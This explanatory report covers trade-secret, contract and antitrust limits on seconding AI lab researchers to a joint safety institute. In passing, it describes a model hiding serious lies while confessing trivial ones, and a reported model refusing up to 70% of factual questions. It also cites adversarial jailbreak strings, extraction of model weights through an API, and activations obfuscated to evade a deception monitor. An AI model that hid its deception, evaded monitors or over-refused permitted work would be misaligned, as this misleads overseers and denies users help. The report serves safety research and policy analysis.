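OpenAI countersued Apple on November 27, 2026. It alleges that Apple's practices let it accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple allegedly encourages staff to use personal accounts and devices for work, then makes it hard for them to separate work from personal material when they leave. OpenAI also alleges that Apple threatened suppliers that work with both companies.

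Another counterclaim concerns a move resembling a secondment, in which an employee left Apple for OpenAI and returned six months later. OpenAI alleges that he sent more than 100 confidential files about its unreleased hardware to personal accounts, and that he may have joined in order to steal them (Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026)). It also alleges that he presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said in October that it had investigated and found no confidential OpenAI information.

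If the presentation took place, what Apple knew will be a central question. Executives who hear a colleague describe the unreleased device of a competitor he recently worked for have an obvious reason to ask how he knows about it. A researcher returning to Lab A could put her managers in the same position by giving a single talk about her year at the institute.

### Why a hardware case matters for research staff

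The *Apple* case is about circuit boards, batteries and metal finishes, but the same DTSA test applies to a method of training a model, and Lin applied it to one in xAI's case. The questions of whether a new employer asked for secrets and whether it knew what it was getting are the same for any technology.

Use of a trade secret is harder to prove in AI than in hardware. Waymo could compare a drawing of Uber's circuit board with its own, and Apple can ask its supplier which process it carried out, but nobody can look at a finished AI model and see which training method produced it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that if xAI's case had survived, xAI would next have had to show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped one of OpenAI's models.

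AI labs that sue each other will therefore probably rely on internal evidence, such as training code, experiment logs and messages between engineers. The difficulty of proving use protects Lab B more than the institute, because Lab B can keep its training methods secret, while the institute's job is to record and share what it learns. If the institute's report recommends a test that makes sense only to someone who knows about Lab A's training change, the report itself is evidence that the institute used the secret.

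### A joint body that asks people about their work

Lin's ruling may not fully protect the institute when it asks researchers about their past work. The questions Lin called routine are ones an employer asks to judge a candidate. The institute already has the researcher and wants the information, so its questions could look more like the interviews Apple describes, even though its motive is much better.

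The wording of a question can determine whether the researcher needs confidential information to answer it. She can use her general skill to answer "What kinds of failure should we test for?", but she needs the unpublished finding to answer "Which change in Lab A's training broke the classifier?" If the institute asked her to bring the experiment logs, it would be asking for the modern equivalent of Apple's parts.

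The institute would also find it harder than OpenAI did to claim ignorance. It knows that every secondee owes their home firm a duty of secrecy, and many of its staff could recognise a valuable training method. If she showed a slide marked "Lab A confidential", nobody watching could plausibly think the label referred to her recruitment. The best innocent explanation would be that Lab A had agreed to let her show it.

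People who passively receive a secret by accident still have some protection. If she mentioned the training-data recipe at lunch, her colleagues would not have acquired it in Lin's sense, but they could still be liable for using it or passing it on. The institute's safest response is to tell Lab A promptly, keep the recipe out of its documents, and ask those who heard it not to repeat it.

One of those colleagues might be on loan from Lab B. She would remain Lab B's employee, and the law often treats what an employee learns in the course of her work as known to the employer. Lab A could therefore argue that Lab B knew as soon as she did. On Lin's reasoning, Lab B would still not be liable for the overheard remark alone, but it would have trouble claiming ignorance if the recipe later appeared in its training code.

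Until Lab A sent a letter objecting to a disclosure, the institute might honestly have believed that Lab A had approved it. Once the letter arrived, the institute would know of the objection, and any further use of the information would be at its own risk. The institute should have one person responsible for answering such letters, to avoid later disputes about who corresponded with whom.

### What the home firm's consent changes

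Authorised disclosure is not misappropriation, so Lab A's consent removes the basis of most claims. If the permission covers these uses, the institute may ask the researcher directly about the unpublished finding, take notes and build a test.

A written list of permitted subjects makes this much easier to prove, but it can also remove an excuse for the institute. Under a vague agreement to "work on deception", its staff could reasonably believe that Lab A had approved a detailed answer about training. They would have reason to know that she was exceeding her permission if they had a list that omitted the recipe. The institute should still use a clear list, because it also makes a breach less likely.

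Consent to one use of a secret does not cover other uses. Lab A might let the institute test models for the flaw but not let Lab B use the same information to improve a product. If a colleague from Lab B knew about that limit and ignored it, Lab A could sue Lab B for using the secret, even though everyone at the institute had heard it lawfully.

The permission must also come from someone entitled to give it. Apple's supplier allegedly carried out the metal-finishing process because someone had misled it about Apple's approval. Liu's former colleagues asked him for help, but engineers usually have no authority to release their company's secrets. The institute should get Lab A's permission from the officer named in the secondment agreement rather than rely on the researcher's belief that her manager would not mind.

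Lab A can give permission only for its own secrets. The researcher may also know how a chip supplier's unreleased processor works because the supplier told Lab A in confidence, or she may remember a method from a lab where she worked before. Those secrets belong to other companies, so Lab A's signed permission would not protect the institute if it asked her about them.

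## What a seconded researcher may contribute to a shared safety effort

Lab A can allow its researcher to tell the institute any secret that Lab A owns, including its training-data recipe. Trade-secret law and her NDA require her to keep these secrets by default, but the lab can release her from that duty for any or all of them. A lab that wants to help with safety but also stay ahead of its rivals will usually permit disclosure of only some secrets, and the secondment agreement has to specify precisely which ones.

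### The secondment agreement

Lab A in effect gives the institute a licence, meaning permission to use something without owning it. The agreement should set out which subjects the researcher may discuss and how much detail she may give on each. For example, Lab A might let her explain everything about the published classifier and name the kind of training that breaks it, but forbid her to disclose the exact settings for that training or anything about the training-data recipe.

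Since nobody can foresee every question that will come up in a year of shared work, the agreement can name an officer at Lab A who may extend these permissions and who must answer requests within, say, two working days. If the officer doesn't answer in time, Lab A will want that to count as a refusal and the institute will want it to count as consent. Refusal is the safer rule, since Lab A can correct a delay but not a mistaken disclosure. The institute should then keep a record of refusals, so that if Lab A turned down every request, the other members would know it was contributing only its researcher's skill.

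The agreement also has to separate what Lab A brings to the institute's projects, which contract lawyers call its "background", from what those projects produce, which they call "results". Lab A keeps its background and licenses it for the institute's projects only. Without a dated record of that background, Lab A and the institute could later argue over whether an improved classifier came from her year at the institute or from earlier work at Lab A. But giving the institute a full description would reveal what Lab A wants to keep secret. Lab A could instead deposit the description with an outside lawyer, or give the institute only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from a file that can later be used to prove the file has not changed.

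Joint ownership of the results works badly. Under US patent law, each co-owner can normally use the invention and license it to others without asking the rest or sharing the money. A jointly held secret is even more fragile, because any owner can end it by publishing it. It is simpler for the institute to own the results and license them free of charge to every member for safety work. Lab A may object that a year of its best researcher's work would then belong to a body its rivals help to run. As a compromise, the institute could return improvements in Lab A's own code to Lab A, provided that the other members could still use them for safety. Whatever the parties choose, the researcher should sign only one assignment of inventions, to avoid the kind of conflict between assignments that led Stanford to lose its claim.

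Some results cannot be separated from background. If the institute builds a test around Lab A's training change, anyone who reads the test may be able to infer the change. Lab A therefore needs to see drafts before publication. Companies that sponsor university research commonly get 30 to 60 days to check a draft for their confidential information. The same period would suit most of the institute's papers, though not an urgent warning about a model already on sale.

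A lab could also use such a review to suppress unfavorable findings. Lab A should be able to remove its own secrets but not the institute's conclusions, and someone independent of both should settle disputes about what it may remove. The agreement should also let the institute keep using finished tests if Lab A withdraws, because otherwise any member could block their use by leaving.

### What labs have agreed to share

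The labs already have an agreement with limits of this kind, although it covers information and not the loan of staff. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded in 2023, and its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three categories of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

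- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in frontier models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including who might attack and by what route.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for instance in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

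The agreement also restricts what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, designing evaluations, improving safeguards and conducting safety research. Members may use the information to develop models, but only for safety-specific practices, such as generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap.

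Lab A's unpublished finding fits awkwardly into the three categories. A deception detector that fails silently is arguably a weakness that compromises a model's safety, so Lab A could report it under the first category. But the Forum's examples are nearly all ways of attacking a model, and Lab A's problem came from its own training. Because the agreement is voluntary, Lab A could also choose not to report the failure. If it did report it, Lab B would be allowed to use the report to repair its own detector, but not to copy the training change for a better product. Lab A would find a breach of that limit hard to prove, for the same reason that use of a training secret is hard to prove in court.

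Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They also used their information-sharing agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms. It has not published a count of reports or an example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had warned it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the labs would have found on their own. The Forum plans to try the arrangement with frontier companies that are not members.

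OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation in 2025 required even less trust. Each lab ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models through the interface outside developers use, with some outer safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

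Neither company had to lend staff or explain how it trained its models. That made the exercise easy to agree on, but it also meant the results covered only how the models behaved. Lab B could run such a test on Lab A's chatbot for months without learning that a training change had broken the classifier.

A lab can also limit its consent to certain purposes. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, *Wired* reported, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

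### Lending people to governments, and evaluators to labs

Labs and governments have published very little about secondments between them. The nearest American scheme is the Tech Force, which the federal government announced in December 2025. Its corporate partners, including OpenAI and Google, can nominate managers to take leave and work for federal agencies. But those managers become government employees, and the scheme is mainly meant to modernise the government's technology, not to test frontier models. That same month, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute agreed to do joint research, for which DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas. Researchers in such a partnership can stay with their own employers.

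A government host can offer a lab one protection that a private institute cannot. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute older than the DTSA, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Act binds the researcher's new colleagues but does not release her from her promises to Lab A, so she would still need the lab's permission to share its confidential information with a government tester, unless the whistleblower protections applied.

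Labs have been more open about movement in the other direction. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

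An embedded evaluator examines a lab's secrets on site and has no job at a rival lab to return to, so the lab takes less risk than it would in a secondment. An evaluator inside Lab A could see both the training change and the broken classifier. But unless Lab A had agreed in advance to let the evaluator warn other companies, Labs B and C would not learn of the problem. Secondments are therefore a better way to spread what several labs have learned, though embedded evaluators are a good way to check a single lab.

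### The planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, is the joint body most likely to need lab staff. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported the plan in September. Stan reports that the companies had wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. The companies modeled the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

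The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying independent auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether it would also test models itself. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, and that some members of the working group think CAISI has too few resources. The choice matters a great deal for a seconded researcher, because she could help write a reporting standard almost entirely from general skill, but would be much more useful to a testing team if she could explain how her lab's models came to behave as they do.

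The available staffing details concern the top posts. The working group has discussed people including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI. The organisers had not yet approached some of the people on the list. The companies have not announced whether the authority would borrow researchers from the labs, or what confidentiality rules would bind them if it did.

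A joint safety body's legal form would affect its confidentiality rules. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, July 2026) compares the lab leaders' proposals and reports that Amodei favoured a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator. Its employees would be subject to the criminal statute on trade secrets. A private authority would depend on contracts and the civil trade-secret statutes, so it would have to write its confidentiality rules before the first researcher arrived.

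### Attack reports and evaluations

Some safety work needs hardly any secret information. A report on how to make one lab's model misbehave can be useful to a rival without any account of how the model was built, because the same attack may work on the rival's model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that strings of characters computed to break the safeguards of small open models also worked, with varying success, on commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

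Suppose Lab A's internal testers have found an unpublished prompt that makes its released chatbot lie. Anyone could find the same prompt, but a researcher seconded from Lab A learned it at work, so her NDA probably covers it. She can still teach her colleagues at the joint body how to search for such prompts, since that is general skill, and let them find their own. If Lab A consents, she can also share the prompt, how often it works and which safeguard failed. Lab A gives away little of commercial value by agreeing. It will mainly want time to fix the fault first, and computer-security researchers have long given software makers such a period, often 90 days, before they publish.

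An evaluation is a set of tasks for a model and a way to score the answers. Without Lab A's consent, the researcher can draw on published work to suggest situations that might lead a model to deceive, find faults in a badly designed test, and recommend that every lab retest its detectors after each change in training. She would need consent to contribute Lab A's private test questions or to build a test for the exact failure that Lab A discovered.

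The institute might also find that failure without her. Its staff could apply many known kinds of training, one at a time, to a model that anyone can download, and run the published classifier after each. If the classifier failed, the institute would have its own result and could warn everyone. The researcher could properly suggest these tests, because retesting is standard practice. But if she put the kind of training that causes the failure at the top of the list, she would be using Lab A's secret to save the institute time. Colleagues with no link to Lab A should choose what to try and in what order, and keep dated notes of their reasons. She could still repair the classifier code when it broke for unrelated reasons.

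This would take computing power and perhaps months of work, and the sweep might still miss the change. Lab A could spare the institute this work by describing the change in one paragraph, which is a good argument for consent when the risk is serious.

### Model internals and training

Studying a model's internals requires its weights, the numbers set in training, or at least its activations. Labs guard both. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues describe recovering one layer from each of two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface for under $20. They also worked out the internal width of a newer model but left that number out of the paper under their arrangement with OpenAI. Anyone with a file of activations could find the same number by counting the entries, so even a small sample from Lab A's next model could reveal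 information the lab wants to keep secret.

Researchers can do a good deal with open models instead. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta lets people download. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), they report that their classifier caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in their tests when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations. They still thought it too weak to be a reliable defence.

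Published work also supports the researcher's most cautious warning. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Luke Bailey and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can keep behaving harmfully while its activations stop looking suspicious to a monitor. In some experiments, the monitor went from catching every attack to catching none. Without consent, she can show Labs B and C the paper and urge them to check their own detectors, but she cannot add that she knows of a real case. With consent, she can say that it happened at a frontier lab during ordinary training, which would alarm them far more than a result from a deliberate attack.

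If Lab A wanted to contribute more without handing over a model, it could keep the weights on its own servers and let the institute send experiments to run there. The researcher would help interpret the results, and Lab A would check each file before releasing it. The institute would depend on Lab A to run the experiments honestly, though an evaluator embedded at the lab could confirm that it had.

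Work on training requires the most secret information, because the institute has to know what made one model deceptive before it can prevent deception in the next. Without consent, the researcher can help only with published training methods and small open models. With full consent, she could share the training change and the conditions under which it breaks the classifier, and the institute could look for a remedy. She would still not need to share the training-data recipe unless the data turned out to be the cause.

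Lab A could also agree to a compromise. It might describe its change in just enough detail for the institute to reproduce the failure in a small model. The institute would use that model to develop a remedy and send it to Lab A, which would test it on a large model and report only whether it worked. Another possibility is a clean team, a separate group that may see rivals' confidential information but may not pass it to colleagues who could use it commercially. Its members would have to be the institute's permanent staff, so the seconded researchers, who know most about training, could not join. Both arrangements slow the work, and a remedy that succeeds in a small model may fail in a large one.

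The labs' existing agreements mostly cover the contributions in this range that need the least secrecy. The Forum's members share information about attacks and dangerous capabilities, and the cross-testing covered released models. A secondment adds most in the more secret work, which the labs have so far done little to share.

### What assigned staff shared at MCC and SEMATECH

American computer and chip companies faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they formed two research consortia in Austin, Texas, to keep up with Japanese competitors. One of them, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), began in 1982 and expected its member companies to supply much of its research staff. But its head, Bobby Ray Inman, found many of the companies' nominees too weak and recruited most of the researchers from elsewhere, according to David Gibson and Everett Rogers's *R&D Collaboration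 on Trial* (1994).

Better recruits solved only part of the problem. Researchers on loan take results home in person, but MCC had fewer of them than it had planned, so its members found its technology harder to absorb. Members also chose which programmes to pay for, and MCC withheld each programme's results from members that had not paid for it. An AI institute could face both difficulties. A lab that fears losing its secrets or its best people can easily protect them by sending someone it can spare.

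SEMATECH, which fourteen American chip makers founded in 1987, relied much more heavily on borrowed staff. About 220 of its roughly 400 technical staff were on assignment from member companies for between six and thirty months, according to Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow's *Sematech: Purpose and Performance* (1996). The Defense Department paid about half of SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million.

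SEMATECH's founders intended its members to develop manufacturing processes together in a shared factory. IBM and AT&T each contributed a memory-chip design and process for the factory to use. But a chip maker's process, the long sequence of steps and settings that turns silicon into working chips, was among its most valuable secrets. Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman, in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (1994), describe how the members' reluctance to share process knowledge helped push the consortium towards a different programme, in which it paid the industry's equipment suppliers to improve their machines and tested the results.

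Every member bought such machines, so all gained from better ones, and each could keep secret how it used them. Engineers on loan from members could discuss why a machine failed without revealing their employer's whole process. Three of the fourteen members left in the early 1990s, and some former members complained that SEMATECH had put equipment makers ahead of process research.

AI labs may well follow the same path. The nearest equivalents to the chip makers' machines are tools that work on any lab's models, such as software for running evaluations or reading activations. Researchers from Labs A, B and C could improve a classifier's code together for a year while each lab kept its training methods private. That work would be useful, but it might not address the cause of the failure that Lab A found. The comparison is also limited because SEMATECH's members wanted to sell more chips, whereas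 an AI lab can suffer from a safety failure at a rival even if it loses no sales to that rival.

Irwin and Klenow also compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip firms. They estimated that membership led the firms to cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year in total, more than SEMATECH's budget. This suggests that the consortium gave members some results they would otherwise have paid for separately. That saves chip makers money, but it would be less welcome in safety research if labs cut back on their own testing, because two teams that test independently can catch each other's mistakes.

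### Why a lab might consent and still hold back

A secondment agreement can require Lab A to send a researcher and permit her to speak, but it cannot easily make her share everything useful. *Disclosure of Know-How in Research Joint Ventures* (Pérez-Castrillo and Sandonís, 1996) models this problem with two firms that have complementary know-how and start a joint project. Sharing this know-how makes the project more likely to succeed, but it also makes the partner a stronger competitor elsewhere. In the model, no court can verify how much a firm has disclosed, so the contract cannot simply require disclosure, and some ventures that would benefit both firms never begin.

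As a simplified example, suppose two rival labs share the value of a joint project equally. Each lab's disclosure would add 10 to that value, but the disclosing lab would lose 6 because its rival becomes stronger. If both disclosed, each would receive 10 and lose 6, for a net gain of 4. But each lab receives only 5 from its own disclosure, which is less than the 6 it loses, so it does better to stay silent whatever the other does. Both therefore stay silent, and neither gains anything.

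Dividing the value differently would not help, because each lab would need at least 60% of it to make disclosure worthwhile, and the shares cannot total 120%. If each lab lost only 4 by disclosing, each would need 40%, and an equal split would work. Limits on use, narrow subjects and enforceable secrecy all reduce that loss, which is the best economic reason for a detailed secondment agreement.

Unlike partners in an ordinary joint project, labs working on safety do not have to divide the benefit. If a warning prevents an accident that would have brought public anger and hasty legislation on the whole industry, Lab A and Lab B might each gain 7. Lab A would then disclose even if it lost 6 by doing so. Part of the institute's task is to find subjects where this is true. A silent failure in a detector that all three labs use is probably one of them, but a better recipe for training data is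 not.

The model also leaves out that people who work together for a year can return favours. If Lab A's researcher explains a failure in March, Lab B's may explain another in April, and a lab that shares nothing will soon be told less. IBM and AT&T's early contributions to SEMATECH served partly to start such an exchange. But reciprocity works poorly for a lab's most valuable secret, because no later favour can make up for losing it.

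### The separate limit in antitrust law

Lab A's consent resolves the trade-secret problem, but sharing the information may still violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and rivals who exchange plans can end up coordinating them. Courts would normally judge a research exchange by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that approach for qualifying joint research, and it limits damages to the actual loss, rather than three times that amount, if the partners notify the government in time. Felstead notes that the act does not protect agreements to restrict output, or exchanges of information about prices, costs and marketing that the research does not reasonably require. The researcher should therefore not disclose Lab A's planned release date, even if Lab A would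 let her. A report on why a classifier fails is the kind of exchange the act was written to cover.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the three companies needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Joint slowdowns raise a harder legal question, and the Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for a broad exemption covering them as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'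 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption even for slowdowns, though many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. Before the first secondment begins, the institute could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department views a particular plan.

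## What a researcher may use after returning to the home firm

When Lab A's researcher goes home at the end of her year, she takes other companies' confidential information with her. Suppose that during the year, a colleague from Lab B told her in confidence about an experiment. Lab B had rewarded a model for confessing whenever it gave a deceptive answer, but gave up after three months because the model had learned to confess its trivial lies and hide the serious ones. Lab B has never published the result. Two weeks after the researcher returns to Lab A, a teammate proposes the same method.

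### What binds her and her employer

The institute probably had her sign an NDA on her first day. If the NDA allows her to use what she learns only for the institute's projects, it covers Lab B's failed experiment, whether or not a court would consider the failure a trade secret. The institute can enforce the NDA, but Lab B can do so only if it is a party to the agreement or if the agreement is clearly meant to protect it.

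The labs will probably also sign an agreement with one another, which matters more to Lab A. xAI had no contract with OpenAI, so it had to prove what OpenAI knew, and failed. But if Lab A has promised that neither it nor its staff will use other members' information outside the institute, Lab B can sue Lab A for breach, perhaps without proving that any manager knew about the use.

Trade-secret law applies even if nobody signed anything. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, someone who learns a secret knowing that it was shared for a limited purpose must ordinarily respect that limit. Courts can infer a duty of secrecy from the circumstances, but they also consider local custom, and expectations about secrecy may differ between nonprofit and company laboratories. The home firm could argue that no such duty arose because everyone at the safety institute talks freely. A written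 confidentiality rule would defeat that argument, but staff would then have to treat casual conversations as confidential too.

A returning researcher may still use public information. In one case, a surgeon attended training on a cosmetic implant under an NDA and later helped develop a competing one. He and the other defendants lost at trial, and the judge awarded more than $17 million on the trade-secret claims, according to IP Update's *Patent disclosure erases trade secret protection*. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed the rulings on both the trade secrets and the NDA. It reasoned that California does not protect "self-evident variants of the known art", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Reverses Trade Secret and Patent Invalidity Rulings* (2026). So if a published paper had already reported that models trained to confess hide their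 worst lies, the researcher could cite it as soon as she returned.

An unpublished failure is less certain to be a trade secret, because courts disagree about whether negative know-how is protected. Hrdy and Lemley (2021) argue that a company can abandon a trade secret, because the law protects only information with independent economic value. Lab A could say that Lab B abandoned the confession method. But Lab B would be protecting the knowledge that the method fails, which stays valuable as long as a rival might waste three months finding out.

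### When a colleague proposes the failed method

The researcher may not tell her team that Lab B tried the method and failed. Telling them would break her NDA and give Lab A knowledge that could make it liable for acting on what she said.

A harder question is whether she may say only "I wouldn't bother with that." She could argue that researchers give such opinions every day, that the remark contains no facts about Lab B, and that she might have doubted the method anyway. Under the *Restatement*, a company has not used a secret if the secret contributed so little that the result really came from other sources. If the team was already leaning against the method, her remark might have contributed too little to count as use.

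But the *Restatement* also treats any conduct that lets someone else learn a secret as disclosure, even if nobody states the secret. Her teammates know where she spent the year, so a flat "no" from her could tell them a lot. Her advice would also save Lab A the three months that Lab B lost. Courthouse News reported that one of the eight secrets Waymo said Levandowski had used at Uber was negative. Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote shortly before the trial that a defendant might use such a secret "by taking its lesson to avoid developing apparently fruitless technology" (*Order re Jury Instruction on Damages Based Only on Acquisition*). So if Lab B's failure is a trade secret and is the reason for her advice, giving the advice probably counts as using the secret.

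In the closest real case, a start-up called CardiAQ hired Neovasc in 2009 to sew animal tissue onto the frames of an experimental heart valve that doctors could insert by catheter. CardiAQ shared details of its prototypes with a Neovasc employee, Randy Lane, under an NDA. That October Lane began developing a competing valve for Neovasc while still working on CardiAQ's, and Neovasc's chief executive decided not to tell CardiAQ. A jury awarded CardiAQ $70 million, which the trial judge raised to $91 million.

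One of the secrets was the history of the valve's development. The trial judge found enough evidence that Lane had used its "dead ends and breakthroughs" to speed up his own design. Writing for the Federal Circuit, Judge Taranto upheld the verdict in *CardiAQ Valve Technologies v. Neovasc Inc* (2017). But because the history included designs that worked, he did not decide whether Massachusetts law protects knowledge of failures alone, which is the question raised by Lab B's single failed experiment.

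The damages in that case were based on the assumption that Neovasc had gained an eighteen-month head start, an estimate drawn partly from how long CardiAQ's own work had taken. By the same reasoning, Lab B could claim that Lab A had gained a head start of about three months. The trial judge refused to make Neovasc suspend its project, partly because the public had an interest in a potentially life-saving device. Lab A could argue that the public has a similar interest in safety research.

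Lab B would also have to describe its secret precisely. Jones Day reports that a federal court in California rejected a claim to "positive and negative learnings" as too vague. Even with a precise description, Lab B might struggle to show that Lab A had used knowledge of the failure, because deciding not to run an experiment leaves few records. Lab B's best evidence would be a message explaining why Lab A's team had dropped the idea.

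### Staying silent or stepping aside

A researcher who learned at Lab B that an experiment failed is legally safer if she says nothing when her team at Lab A plans to run it. If the team then runs the experiment, Lab A gains nothing from Lab B's failure. Her duty of loyalty to Lab A does not require her to speak, because American agency law does not make employees disclose information that they have a superior duty to someone else to keep confidential. But she may still be using the secret if she quietly avoids the project and spends the time on something more promising.

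Keeping quiet about failed research also seems wasteful, but James Pooley, writing for IPWatchdog, defends it, arguing that firms invest more in risky research if competitors cannot skip the failures. A second team also probably won't repeat the first team's work exactly, and it may see something useful in a result that the first team dismissed. That argument is weaker for safety work. If Lab A's team does not notice that its model has learned to hide serious lies, the lab may release a model that deceives people.

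A court might excuse a researcher who discloses a trade secret to warn of a danger. According to the *Restatement*, judges are likely to recognise a privilege to disclose some secrets that bear on public health or safety, although the law on non-commercial disclosures is unclear. The privilege might not protect her from a claim for breach of contract, so she should get legal advice before relying on it.

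She could instead step aside and tell her team that she cannot discuss the subject, but her colleagues may learn to interpret her absences. If she withdraws only when she knows that an idea fails, colleagues who gave the method an even chance of working can infer that it will not work. They learn less if she withdraws whenever she has confidential results on a subject, good or bad, because her absence then shows only that someone at the institute had worked on it. Lab A should agree on a list of broad subjects with the institute before she returns, and keep her out of all of them. A broad list reveals less, but it keeps her out of many discussions where she knows nothing secret.

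The best solution is to get Lab B's permission to share a short warning. The researcher should not ask Lab B directly, because her request could reveal that Lab A is about to try the method. An officer of the institute could instead ask Lab B to release several results at once, without saying who wants them or why.

### Using a secret without realising it

The researcher may also use something from Lab B months later, believing she thought of it herself. In *Booth v. Stutz Motor Car Co.* (1932), a carmaker's chief engineer had studied an outsider's designs before the company returned them. When the company later built a similar car, the engineer denied copying them. The Seventh Circuit held the company liable anyway, reasoning that even if he was telling the truth, he must have absorbed the designs unconsciously.

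Murphy argues that the knowledge requirement in today's statutes should usually protect an employee who honestly mistakes a memory for her own idea. A seconded researcher would find that defence harder to make than most employees would, because she and Lab A both know that rivals have been sharing secrets with her for a year.

A residuals clause in the members' agreement would protect her more reliably. Murphy observes that companies often negotiate this protection when their own staff will receive another firm's secrets, but do not offer it in the agreements their employees sign. The clause would leave Lab B's secrets less protected. Negative results are among the easiest secrets to remember, so a broad clause would give away almost every one that anyone mentioned at the institute. A clause limited to safety topics would give away less.

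### What clean teams can and cannot do

Companies planning a merger have a similar problem, because they need information about each other but will remain competitors if the deal fails. FTC guidance recommends clean teams that exclude anyone responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy. Outside lawyers should vet each member, and reports to other staff should contain only aggregated information that lawyers have checked. When bidding ends, everyone who received confidential information should follow the agreed instructions for destroying it, which may also cover their own analyses.

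Lab A could give the institute's confidential reports to a clean team of two or three people outside its model-training groups. The team would tell the rest of the company only what the other labs had cleared. But the researcher could not join that team and also return to her old job, because that job is to help decide how Lab A trains its models. Aggregation doesn't help much either, because a single failed experiment can't be hidden in an average the way one customer's price can. JD Supra's *FTC Cautions on M&A Antitrust Risks* calls clean teams cumbersome even for a merger, and a permanent institute would need them for years.

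Software companies use a stricter method called a clean room, in which programmers who have never seen a rival's code write a replacement. The software company Altai adopted it after learning that a programmer it had hired from Computer Associates had copied about 30% of an Altai program from his old employer's code. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, Altai locked away his copy of that code, excluded him from the rewrite, and assigned eight programmers who had not worked on the earlier version. Altai still paid $364,444 in damages for the earlier version, but the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates v. Altai, Inc* (1992) confirmed that the rewritten program did not infringe copyright.

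That success does not carry over fully to trade secrets, because trade-secret law can protect the ideas behind a program, while copyright protects only how it is written. ReactOS, a project to build a free Windows-compatible operating system, describes the American version of a clean room as one person taking the original apart and writing documentation for another to read. If Lab A's second team learned from such documentation not to reward confessions, it would be using Lab B's secret even though it had never met anyone from Lab B. The *Altai* case did not test this point because, according to the Second Circuit's later opinion, the trade-secret claim eventually failed because it was filed too late.

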